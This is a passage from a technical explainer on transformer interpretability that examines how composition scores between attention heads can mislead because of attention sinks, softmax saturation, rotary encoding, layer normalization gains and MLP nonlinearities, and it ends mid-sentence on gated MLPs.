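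In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. On every input, they set the flagged heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's. The average length of a head's output vectors, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best criterion in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. A criterion based on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of inactive heads.

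The first-token criterion can miss heads because a sink need not be the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives punctuation as an example, and recommends looking for tokens that combine a high attention weight with a short value vector. A head can also spread its attention over several tokens with short values. For someone checking a list of edges, the simplest measurement is the length of the writer's output after multiplication by $W_O$. (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before that step.)

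A head that is idle on one kind of text may be active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. In their own experiments, the set of heads they zeroed changed from one input to the next. So a finding that a writer head is idle, and that the edges leaving it are inert, applies only to the dataset on which it was measured.

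### What the softmax cancels

Suppose a writer does write something, but it writes the same vector $v$ at every position. Its key-edge term is then $\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, v$, which does not depend on $j$. The edge adds the same amount to the scores of all positions that a query can attend to, and softmax ignores such a shift. Three positions make this easy to check:

| Change | Scores | Attention weights |
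|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Add 5 to all three | 7, 6, 5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Add 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 | 7.0, 6.1, 4.9 | 0.654, 0.266, 0.080 |
| Add 5 to the third only | 2, 1, 5 | 0.047, 0.017, 0.936 |
| Add 10 to the third only | 2, 1, 10 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.9995 |
| Multiply all three by 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that attention depends only on differences between scores. An edge that adds about 5 to the score at every position therefore has a large term but almost no effect, as the third row shows, while one that adds 5 at a single position draws most of the attention to that position.

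The cancellation applies to keys but not to queries. If the constant vector enters the reader's query, the term is $v^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, \bar{x}_j$, which varies with $j$ and so favours some keys over others. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves that a bias on the keys has no effect on attention, while a bias on the queries helps to shape the pattern. A writer whose output is constant can therefore change a reader's attention pattern through its query edge but not through its key edge. On a value edge, the constant vector adds a fixed bias to the reader's output wherever the reader attends, because the attention weights sum to one, and it carries no information from one token to another.

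Most writers' outputs are partly constant across positions, and only the varying part of a key edge affects the reading head's attention pattern. *WildCat* (2026), a paper on faster attention, uses the fact that subtracting the mean key from every key leaves a head's output unchanged. Before measuring a key edge on text, it is useful to subtract the writer's mean output over positions from its output at each position and see how much remains. The constant part doesn't quite cancel in a real model, because layer normalization rescales each position by a different gain.

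Broadcasting from the first token comes close to the constant case. The first position in a language model can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, the stream there is the same on every text. A head that attends only to that position writes a fixed vector, but the amount it writes can vary with how much attention it gives that position. If the head puts 95% of its weight on the first token at most positions but only 20% where it finds a match, the amount of the fixed vector at each position shows whether there was a match. A later head could read this information through its keys, and subtracting the mean would preserve it.

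### When the softmax is saturated

Adding 5 to the third score in the table raises its weight from 0.090 to 0.936. Adding another 5 raises it only to 0.9995. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$, which is close to zero when the weight is near zero or one. In such a saturated pattern, moderate changes to the scores barely change the weights.

A key or query edge can therefore carry a strong, varying signal and still have almost no effect when removed. Suppose one position's attention score is 10 higher than that of the only other position, and an edge contributes 3 of those 10. Removing the edge reduces the gap to 7, and the first position's attention weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.9991. The edge helps direct the reading head's attention to that position, but on this input the other contributions are enough. Removing several such edges together could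 have a large effect even if removing each one alone has almost none.

How close a head is to saturation also depends on the query. Tripling all the scores in the table raises the largest weight from 0.665 to 0.950 without changing the order of the weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* shows that a longer query has this effect, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues remark that QK weights are not comparable between different query vectors and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them. A composition score combines all possible queries in one norm, so it can't show how sensitive the reading head is on a given token.

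### Value edges and matching positions

On a value edge, the reader's softmax doesn't have to respond to the writer, but the reader has to attend to a position where the writer has written. Writing out $u_j$ gives the amount that travels from position $k$ to position $i$:

$$(A^{b}A^{a})_{ik} = \sum_{j} A^{b}_{ij} A^{a}_{jk}$$

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a "virtual attention head". Two previous-token heads, for example, make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

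If the two patterns don't meet at any intermediate position, the combined weight is zero whatever the composition score. In the IOI sentence, the duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads attend there, so they receive the signal. A head with the same value weights that attended from the last token to "store" would have the same value scores but receive none of the signal. More commonly, the reader attends to the first token and receives only what the writer wrote there, which is the same for every text that begins with that token.

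Elhage and colleagues also measured how much value composition contributed to their two-layer model. They recorded the attention patterns, held them fixed and removed every path through two heads in succession. Removing these paths, which they call virtual heads, had a fairly small effect on the loss, although they speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is one such case, because its S-inhibition heads depend on value edges.

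### How low-scoring edges can matter

The composition score can also greatly underestimate an edge's strength, because it replaces the heads' actual input vectors with white noise. Suppose the product of two heads' matrices has a single direction with gain $g$, as when the heads share only one direction of the stream. White noise in 768 dimensions has only a small part of its length along any one direction, so the typical contribution to the attention score, before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, is $g$. If the writer's averaged input has the same length but lies entirely along the direction that the product reads, the contribution is $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ times as large. If the vector on the other side of the attention score is also fully aligned, the factor is 768.

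Real vectors won't be perfectly aligned, but training can align them to some extent, and one would expect this in heads that carry one specific signal. The edges from the S-inhibition heads to name mover 9.9 fit this description, and their ordinary scores did not stand out.

A small contribution can also change which of two positions gets more attention when they are nearly tied. If "John" has a score of 10 and "Mary" has 9.5, a head gives them weights of 0.622 and 0.378. An edge that adds 1 to the score for "Mary" reverses the two weights. If the gap were 10 instead of 0.5, the same edge would shift less than 0.0001 of the weight. The edge adds 1 in both cases, so the difference comes from the other terms of the attention score. Shifting attention changes the head's output only if the two tokens have different value vectors, as they do for a head that copies names.

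Both conditions depend on the input, so adjusting the threshold cannot reveal these edges. Methods that trace attention scores on real inputs start from the vectors those inputs produce.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so information about position travels in the stream like everything else and the four-term split includes it. The Pythia models and many others use rotary position encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, and only the difference between the two rotations affects the score:

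$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R(i-j)\, W_K\, x_j$$

There is now a separate QK matrix, $W_Q^{\top} R(\Delta) W_K$, for each distance $\Delta = i - j$. At distance zero the rotation is the identity, so the matrix is $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. A composition score without the rotation therefore describes a token that attends to itself. Wang's formulas for key and query edges contain no rotation, so the key and query results for the Pythia models describe that case. Value edges are not affected because they don't involve the QK matrix.

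Changing the distance between two tokens can reverse the sign of their query-key dot product without changing the head's composition scores. Suppose a head uses a single pair of dimensions that rotates by one radian per token, and a query and key point in the same direction before rotation. At a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, their dot product is proportional to $\cos\Delta$, which is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. The match therefore raises the token's attention score at distance 0 and lowers it at distance 3. If the head's query weights have equal gains in both dimensions, its composition scores are identical at all four distances, because a rotation doesn't change the Frobenius norm.

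Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, gives a more general reason to distrust the plain product. Without rotary encoding, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$ does not change the head's behaviour. A head of width 64 therefore has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ degrees of freedom that have no effect. In Morrow's analysis, rotary encoding reduces this number from the square of the width to the width itself, because the inserted matrix must commute with the rotations. Almost all other insertions then change where the head attends at nonzero distances, but they leave $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and hence every composition score, unchanged.

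Scoring the correct operator takes little computation if the distance is known. In the factored formula for a key edge, $R(\Delta)^{\top} g_Q\, R(\Delta)$ replaces $g_Q$ in both the numerator and the denominator, and the matrices remain 64 × 64. For a query edge, $R(\Delta)\, g_K\, R(\Delta)^{\top}$ replaces $g_K$. For a previous-token head, $\Delta = 1$. An induction head's attention distance depends on how far apart two copies of a token are, so its edges need to be scored at a range of distances. Even then, the norm doesn't show changes of sign like the one above, so it is safer to check a few real queries and keys.

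Rotary encoding also makes one kind of edge less likely. Induction heads based on query composition use positions stored in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this works only if the model puts position embeddings there. Rotary models don't do so directly, but Wang found that the streams of Pythia models still carry some information about position, so such edges remain possible.

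### Switching heads instead of edges

If attention can turn an edge off on one input and on for another, a model might be able to change its connections from token to token. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* that ordinary transformers can do this only for whole heads. The virtual weight between a writer and a reader is fixed. Layer normalization rescales all writers at a position by the same factor, so it can't strengthen one relative to another. The remaining mechanism is the attention sink. A head that attends to a sink writes almost nothing, which turns off all its outgoing edges.

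Xiao and colleagues call such a model "node-gated". Let $g_i$ be nonzero when writer $i$ is on, and $g'_j$ nonzero when reader $j$ is on. The strength of the edge between them is its fixed virtual weight multiplied by $g_i g'_j$. Suppose one task needs writer 1 to feed reader 1 and writer 3 to feed reader 3, both at the same token. All four must be on, so if the virtual weights between the two circuits are nonzero, writer 1 also feeds reader 3 and writer 3 feeds reader 1, and the circuits interfere. Setting those weights to zero would prevent this, but then no input could connect the two circuits.

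A model could get around the restriction by keeping several copies of each reader, wired to different writers, and turning on only the right copy. Xiao and colleagues prove that connecting each reader to any writer, independently of the other readers, requires one copy of the reader per writer. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has 36 readers (head inputs) and 120 writers (earlier heads), so it would need 120 copies of each reader. The model has far fewer spare heads than that, so many of its circuits must share heads and tolerate some interference.

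The argument has limits, some of which Xiao and colleagues state. Sinks turn heads off only approximately. The theorem also excludes MLP layers, which could in principle copy one writer's output into a space that only one reader uses.

The theorem is also limited by its definition of a connection. Xiao and colleagues count an edge as on whenever its virtual weight and both gates are nonzero, regardless of what the writer outputs. But a head can write along many directions, and different readers can read different ones. A writer whose output lies along one reader's direction on some tokens and another's on others does select between edges, through the content of its output. The signals in the IOI circuit are narrow enough to allow this. The theorem is therefore best read as describing what sinks and normalization can do apart from that content.

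Xiao and colleagues also built LoomFormer, an architecture in which each head selects, at every token, which earlier outputs to read. A 432-million-parameter version lowered the loss from 2.443 to 2.266. When those selections were fixed after training, as they are in an ordinary transformer, 56% of the improvement remained. The disappearance of the other 44% suggests that fixed connections make a model perform worse, although the comparison doesn't show how ordinary transformers compensate for them.

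In their measurements of Pythia-2.8B on ordinary text, only 22.9% of heads in the upper half of the model's 32 layers were active, meaning not resting on a sink. If heads became active independently, about 5% of the edges within those layers would have both ends active. Heads in the same circuit probably become active together, so the figure for real connections should be higher. Even so, Wang's procedure selects 115,164 edges in this model, and many of them must be idle on a typical token.

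Checking heads before edges saves work because a writer's outgoing edges all turn off together. A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has 252 outgoing edges, and if its output is negligible throughout a dataset, one measurement rules out all of them for that dataset. For readers, this shortcut works only for value edges. A reader at rest still computes queries and keys, and a query or key edge may be making it attend to the sink. Removing that edge could turn the head on, so query and key edges can't be ruled out just because the head writes nothing while they are in place.

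## What layer normalization does to an edge

A composition score can include the fixed steps of layer normalization exactly, but not the normalization gain. Only some comparisons between edges hold regardless of the gain.

### Folding the fixed parts into the weights

Two of the fixed steps are matrix multiplications. Subtracting the mean multiplies the stream $x$ by $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and applying the learned constants multiplies it by the diagonal matrix $\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)$. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the entries and $\beta$ the learned bias, or shift. The division by $\sigma(x)$ affects the whole vector equally, so it can move to the front of the product. A head's key is then

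$$W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\widetilde{W}_K\, x + W_K\beta, \qquad \widetilde{W}_K = W_K \operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\, P$$

Queries and values work the same way. The folded matrix $\widetilde{W}_K$ replaces $W_K$ in the composition score. The shift adds the constant $W_K\beta$ to the head's bias. The score leaves this constant out because it does not come from any writer. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which has no centering or shift, so only $\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)$ needs folding.

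The gain, $1/\sigma(x)$, can't be folded into a fixed weight matrix. Doubling $x$ doubles the output of any such matrix, but leaves the normalized vector unchanged because $\sigma(x)$ doubles too.

The reader removes whatever a writer adds along $\mathbf{1}$, so Wang replaces the writer's $W_O$ with $P W_O$. The numerator of the score doesn't change, because $PP = P$. Without the replacement, the writer's norm in the denominator would include the part that no reader receives, making the score too low.

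The learned constants can matter a great deal. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stream dimensions that hold very large values at most tokens. The constants for these dimensions can be as small as 0.006, against an average of about 1. Before the constants are folded into the weights, a reader with an ordinary weight on such a dimension appears to read it at full strength, but a constant of 0.006 reduces what it receives to 0.6%.

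### How much folding changes the scores

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared scores from the original weights of GPT-2 small with scores from weights that they had folded and centered. For each of the three inputs, they listed the 20 highest-scoring edges before and after. The table shows how many edges appear in both lists:

| Input | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
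| Key | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Value | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Preprocessing the weights doesn't change the model's output, but only 16 of the 60 top composition scores were still among the top scores afterward. Many pairs of heads now had top edges through both queries and keys, and edges between distant layers appeared among the top query and key scores for the first time.

A composition score should use the folded weights, because they describe what the reading head takes from the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that the projection kernel's stability may mean it captures intrinsic properties of the heads, but stability alone is weak evidence for that. If the learned constants scale a dimension to nearly zero, a good measure of the connection should change when it includes them.

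Software can change the weights without the user noticing. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, used to fold and center weights by default when it loaded a model. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, added a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. Version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. The same analysis can therefore produce a very different list of edges after an upgrade.

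### When the gain preserves the ranking of edges

Wang argues that the gain doesn't affect the ranking of edges into one reader, because it multiplies all of them equally. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is true at a single position for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

The argument fails for averages over positions with different gains. Suppose two writers feed the same reader at two positions:

| | Gain | A before gain | B before gain | A after gain | B after gain |
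|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Position 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The gain preserves the order at each position, but it reverses the order of the averages. Writer A's largest contribution comes where the reader's gain is low. In general, if $s$ is a writer's contribution before the gain and $\lambda$ is the gain, then

$$\operatorname{mean}(\lambda s) = \operatorname{mean}(\lambda)\operatorname{mean}(s) + \operatorname{cov}(\lambda, s)$$

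The first term preserves the ranking, but the covariance can change it. The covariance is −1.8 for A and zero for B, which contributes the same amount at both positions. The ranking therefore holds if the writers' contributions don't vary systematically with the gain. It may not hold when one writer is most active at positions where the residual stream is unusually large, such as the first token. Multiplying each contribution by the gain at its position before averaging removes the error.

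Wang's argument also doesn't cover comparisons between readers. Readers in different layers receive different streams at the same position, so their gains differ. All the heads in one layer of GPT-2 share a gain at each position, but an attention score contains the gains at both the query's and the key's positions, while a value contains only the gain at the position the head attends to.

In a chain of edges, the gains multiply because layer normalization rescales the information each time a head reads it. If the gain at each read can vary by a factor of two, the strength of a chain through three heads can vary by a factor of eight with no change in the weights. Wang acknowledges this uncertainty and notes that the spread of $\sigma(x)$ determines its size at each step.

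### Why the same write counts for less in later layers

Each component adds to the stream, so the stream usually grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length one, the squared lengths add up on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_\ell\Big\|^2 = L$$

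The stream then has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. To have a comparable influence, for example to overwrite what is already there, the next layer must write a vector of about that length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that the length can grow roughly linearly early in training, when the layers' outputs point in about the same direction as the embedding.

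The same growth weakens an early head's output when a late head reads it. In GPT-2 small, layer 4 reads the sum of nine terms (the embedding and eight outputs from attention and MLP layers), and layer 10 reads the sum of 21. If all the terms were independent and equally long, the gain in layer 10 would be $\sqrt{9/21} \approx 0.65$ times the gain in layer 4. The output of a head in layer 2 would then be about a third weaker when it reached a head in layer 10 than when it reached an identical head in layer 4, although the two edges would have the same composition score.

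According to *DepthBench* (2026), deeper layers contribute progressively less, a widely recognized problem known as "Pre-LN dilution" or the "Curse of Depth". Trained models partly compensate by writing larger vectors in later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* attributes the larger outputs mainly to the learned constants $\gamma$. A composition score shows neither the dilution nor this compensation, because it divides out the sizes of both matrices. A more informative number to record beside the score is the length of the writer's output divided by the length of the stream where the reader reads it.

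### Very large activations at the first token

The residual stream vector often has a much larger norm at the first token than elsewhere. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 medium this norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. The jump cuts the layer normalization gain at that position to about a seventh of its previous value, which weakens everything written there earlier by the same factor when later layers read it.

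A few dimensions can cause such a jump. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found two dimensions with values above 1,000 at the first token. In a stream with 4,096 entries of size 1, raising two of them to 1,000 increases the root mean square, which RMSNorm divides by, from 1 to about 22. All the other entries then reach the reader at less than a twentieth of their previous strength, and the normalized vector points almost entirely along the two large dimensions. Qiu and colleagues explain that the first token's key then depends on only a few fixed columns of the key matrix, which helps make that token an attention sink. Other writers have little influence on the key, even if their key edges have high composition scores.

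Qiu and colleagues found none of these first-token values in GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters that serve as attention sinks, but some of its dimensions were still unusually large at most tokens. Such dimensions lower the gain throughout the text, which seems to be why they are useful. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with the stream's values capped at 100, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by only 0.006.

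### Effects that pass through the gain

A writer can therefore affect a reader even if the virtual weight between them is zero. Suppose the centered stream has length 10 and a writer adds a vector of length 5, perpendicular to the stream and to every direction the reader reads. The stream's length becomes $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.2$, so normalization scales every other writer's contribution to 89% of its former strength, even though the composition score of this edge is zero. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) separates the two effects at a model's output, where the writers' contributions add up in the numerator while $\sigma$ depends on all of them jointly.

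Trained models use this route. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium have large output weights but affect all the model's output scores about equally. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons with its average, and the loss increased. In a version of the model without layer normalization, the same change had no effect. Because $\sigma$ is shared, nearly every component has some influence on nearly every later one, and a list of virtual weights can't include these connections.

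The gain also changes when a researcher ablates a component, meaning removes its output or replaces it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work this out for a head in the last layer. Let $S$ be the number that the final normalization divides by before the ablation, and $S'$ the number afterwards. The score of the correct next token, its logit, changes by

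$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, calculated with the original divisor. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and everything that remains gets stronger. Suppose the logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, less than half of its contribution.

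Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text. They estimate that the gain may account for 30% of self-repair, the tendency of the rest of the model to make up for an ablated head.

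The same happens at any reader inside the model. If a test removes one edge and recomputes $\sigma$, every other edge into that reader changes too. If the test freezes $\sigma$ at its original value, it isolates what the edge delivered, but the model would never run in that state. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different quantities, so a reported effect is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which test produced it. Gradient-based methods are affected too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats $\sigma$ as a constant because ordinary gradients include the compensation and underestimate a component's importance.

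*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares recomputed and frozen divisors on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. It removes the name movers and ranks the other heads by how much their contributions grow, which should put the known backup name movers at the top. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the result was 0.941 with recomputed divisors and 0.983 with frozen ones. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth with frozen divisors, so most of that growth was not caused by changes in the divisors. The average change in the other heads went from about zero with recomputed divisors to −0.030 with frozen ones, so recomputing had hidden a small decline in their contributions.

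### Models that normalize in other places

So far, each reader has normalized the stream just before reading it. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition instead, as *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_\ell + F(x_\ell)\big)$$

In this design, an early write passes through every later normalization on its way to the reader. The virtual weight must include all the learned constants along the way, and earlier writes pass through more gains than later ones. The ranking of writers from different layers then depends on the input, even at one position.

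Some current models normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, as well as normalizing its input. This arrangement, called SandwichNorm, appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The learned constants of the output normalization fold into the writer's matrix. The gain of the output normalization depends on the combined output of all the heads in the layer, so only heads in the same layer share it. Wang's ranking argument therefore holds only among writers in the same layer.

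Output normalization also changes the test for idle heads. If every head in a layer writes very little, the normalization enlarges their combined output to a standard size, so a head's output length is informative only after normalization. The learned constants largely determine the size of a layer's total output, so how much each attention layer writes can be roughly estimated from the weights alone.

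The Beam model also divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs it contains, to keep the stream from growing too large. This division shrinks every part of the stream equally and the next normalization cancels it, so it doesn't undo the dilution of individual writes.

Other models, including Qwen3, normalize each head's queries and keys. Write $\operatorname{rms}$ for the root mean square of a vector's entries and $m$ for the width of the head. Without biases or rotary encoding, and with the learned constants folded into the weights, the attention score is

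$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{(\widetilde{W}_Q x_i)^{\top}(\widetilde{W}_K x_j)}{\operatorname{rms}(\widetilde{W}_Q x_i)\,\operatorname{rms}(\widetilde{W}_K x_j)}$$

The stream's gain cancels because it scales the key and the key's root mean square equally. The gain that replaces it is specific to one head. A write that makes up 1% of the stream can make up most of a head's key if the head's key projection discards nearly everything else, and the second normalization then keeps that write at close to full strength. All writers into that key at that position still share one gain, so it doesn't change their ranking there.

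This design also limits attention scores. If all the learned constants of the query and key normalization equal 1, a head of width 64 can only produce scores between −8 and 8. When an edge already dominates a key, making its vector longer can't raise the score much further, but removing the edge rescales everything else in the key. The query and key normalization doesn't affect value edges, which keep the ordinary gain.

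### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, showed that GPT-2 small can work without layer normalization after further training on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each $\sigma(x)$ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens, which makes the operation linear. Replacing every $\sigma(x)$ at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They also added a term to the loss to keep the stream's standard deviation similar across positions.

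The table shows how much higher the loss was than that of the better of two comparison models, the original GPT-2 and a copy with the same amount of further training but its normalization intact:

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.067 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.025 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | +0.014 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The filtered version of the Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the training data. On the unfiltered version, a few sequences raised the XL model's average loss to 130. Longer training did not close the gap to the comparison models. The modified models were also overconfident, which is consistent with the confidence neurons no longer having their effect.

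In these models the gain is the same at every position, so an edge's strength is its virtual weight times a known constant. Averaging over positions no longer changes the ranking of edges into a reader, and each step in a chain has a fixed factor. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first token stays at a length of about 300 to 500 in all layers. However, the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so attention sinks don't depend entirely on very large activations. Further training changed the weights, so composition scores have to be recomputed for these models. Baroni and colleagues warn that the models' internals are similar but not identical to those of the originals.

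Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head contributes to the output by using the original divisor, which amounts to freezing the gain. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the result of subtracting each head's output and recomputing the normalization. The average difference was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the copy with normalization intact, and zero in the model without normalization, where the method became exact. The choice between freezing and recomputing the gain can therefore change the measured effect of a typical head by about half.

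Researchers had suspected that layer normalization caused much of the error in attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. On 480 IOI prompts, Baroni and colleagues found errors of about the same size with and without normalization, which suggests that most of the error comes from the model's other nonlinear operations.

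## What MLP layers do to an edge

The nonlinear activation functions in MLP layers leave two gaps in a list of composition scores. A head-to-head score omits every route on which an MLP layer reads the writing head's output and passes a changed version to the reading head. Scoring individual neurons adds those routes, but the scores still don't show which neurons are active on a given token.

### Routes between two heads

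An MLP layer can copy, transform or cancel a head's output before a later head reads it, but it can't move that output to another token. The head pairs that Wang selected in GPT-2 small are a median of five layers apart, with five MLP layers between the two heads at that distance. The signal can pass through any combination of these MLP layers or bypass them all, which gives $2^5 = 32$ routes, not counting those through other heads. The composition score describes only the direct route. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and its MLP read the same input in parallel, so a head can't feed the MLP in its own layer, which halves the number of routes.

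Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron's input, before the activation function, is a linear function of the stream. A score from a head to a neuron therefore has the same basis as a score between two heads. Wang treats neuron $m$ as a reader with one input direction $\hat r_m$ and as a writer with one output direction $\hat w_m$, both of length one. With the small $g$ matrices from the fast method above, the scores from head $a$ to the neuron and from the neuron to the keys of head $b$ are

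$$C^2_{a \to m} = \frac{x^{\top} g_V^{a}\, x}{\operatorname{tr}(g_O^{a} g_V^{a})}, \quad x = (W_O^{a})^{\top} \hat r_m \qquad\qquad C^2_{m \to b} = \frac{y^{\top} g_Q^{b}\, y}{\operatorname{tr}(g_Q^{b} g_K^{b})}, \quad y = W_K^{b}\, \hat w_m$$

The chance level is still $1/d$. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and about 10.2 million edges between heads and neurons. If a head scores high with a neuron and the neuron scores high with a later head, a route between the heads is possible. Whether that route transmits anything depends on the neuron's activation function.

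### The slope of the activation function

Let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ be the MLP's two matrices, with the fixed parts of layer normalization folded into $W_{\text{in}}$. Neuron $m$ has the input $h_m = r_m^{\top} x / \sigma(x) + b_m$, where $r_m^{\top}$ is a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_m$ is a bias. Its output is $\phi(h_m)\, w_m$, where $\phi$ is the activation function and $w_m$ is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. If a writer changes $h_m$ slightly, the neuron's activation changes by that amount times the slope $\phi'(h_m)$. With the gain held fixed, the connection from writer $W$ through this MLP layer to reader $R$ is

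$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, R\, W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, W \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_m \phi'(h_m)\, (R\, w_m)(r_m^{\top} W)$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. If every slope were 1, $D$ would be the identity and one could score the remaining product like any other edge. In a real model, $D$ differs between tokens because each $h_m$ depends on the whole stream.

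ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is 0 or 1. GeLU's slope is close to 0 for large negative inputs, 0.5 at zero and close to 1 for large positive inputs, but it peaks at 1.13 for inputs near 1.4 and falls to −0.13 near −1.4. A weakly inactive neuron can therefore shrink a signal and reverse its sign.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to reverse a connection completely. Suppose a writer sends a signal $s$ to neurons A and B, which both read it with weight 1. A writes with weight +1 along a direction that a later head reads, and B writes with weight −1 along the same direction. The rest of the stream adds $c_A$ and $c_B$ to the neurons' inputs, so the later head receives

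$$\operatorname{ReLU}(s + c_A) - \operatorname{ReLU}(s + c_B)$$

The table shows what happens when the writer's signal rises from 0 to 1:

| $c_A$ | $c_B$ | Active neurons | Received at $s = 0$ | Received at $s = 1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| −2 | 2 | B | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row. A and B also have identical scores with the writer and with the reader, because a Frobenius norm ignores sign. Setting all slopes to 1 and multiplying the matrices gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which would suggest no connection. Average slopes measured on text would not help either if the four cases are equally common, because each neuron's average slope would be 0.5 and the two contributions would still cancel.

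The effect also depends on the size of the writer's own signal. In the first row, raising $s$ from 0 to 5 increases what the head receives from 2 to only 4, although the slope at $s = 0$ predicts 7, because neuron B becomes active at $s = 2$ and cancels any further increase. For one MLP layer with a fixed gain, replacing each neuron's slope with its average slope between its inputs without and with the writer gives the exact change, even for a large write. Here the averages are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so the change is $5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 2$. With several layers in a row, the first changes the inputs of the next, so the slopes there change too.

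### Gated MLPs

Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the stream twice and multiplies the two readings. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 such models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In the common SwiGLU version, a neuron has a gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$. For a normalized stream $x$, its activation is

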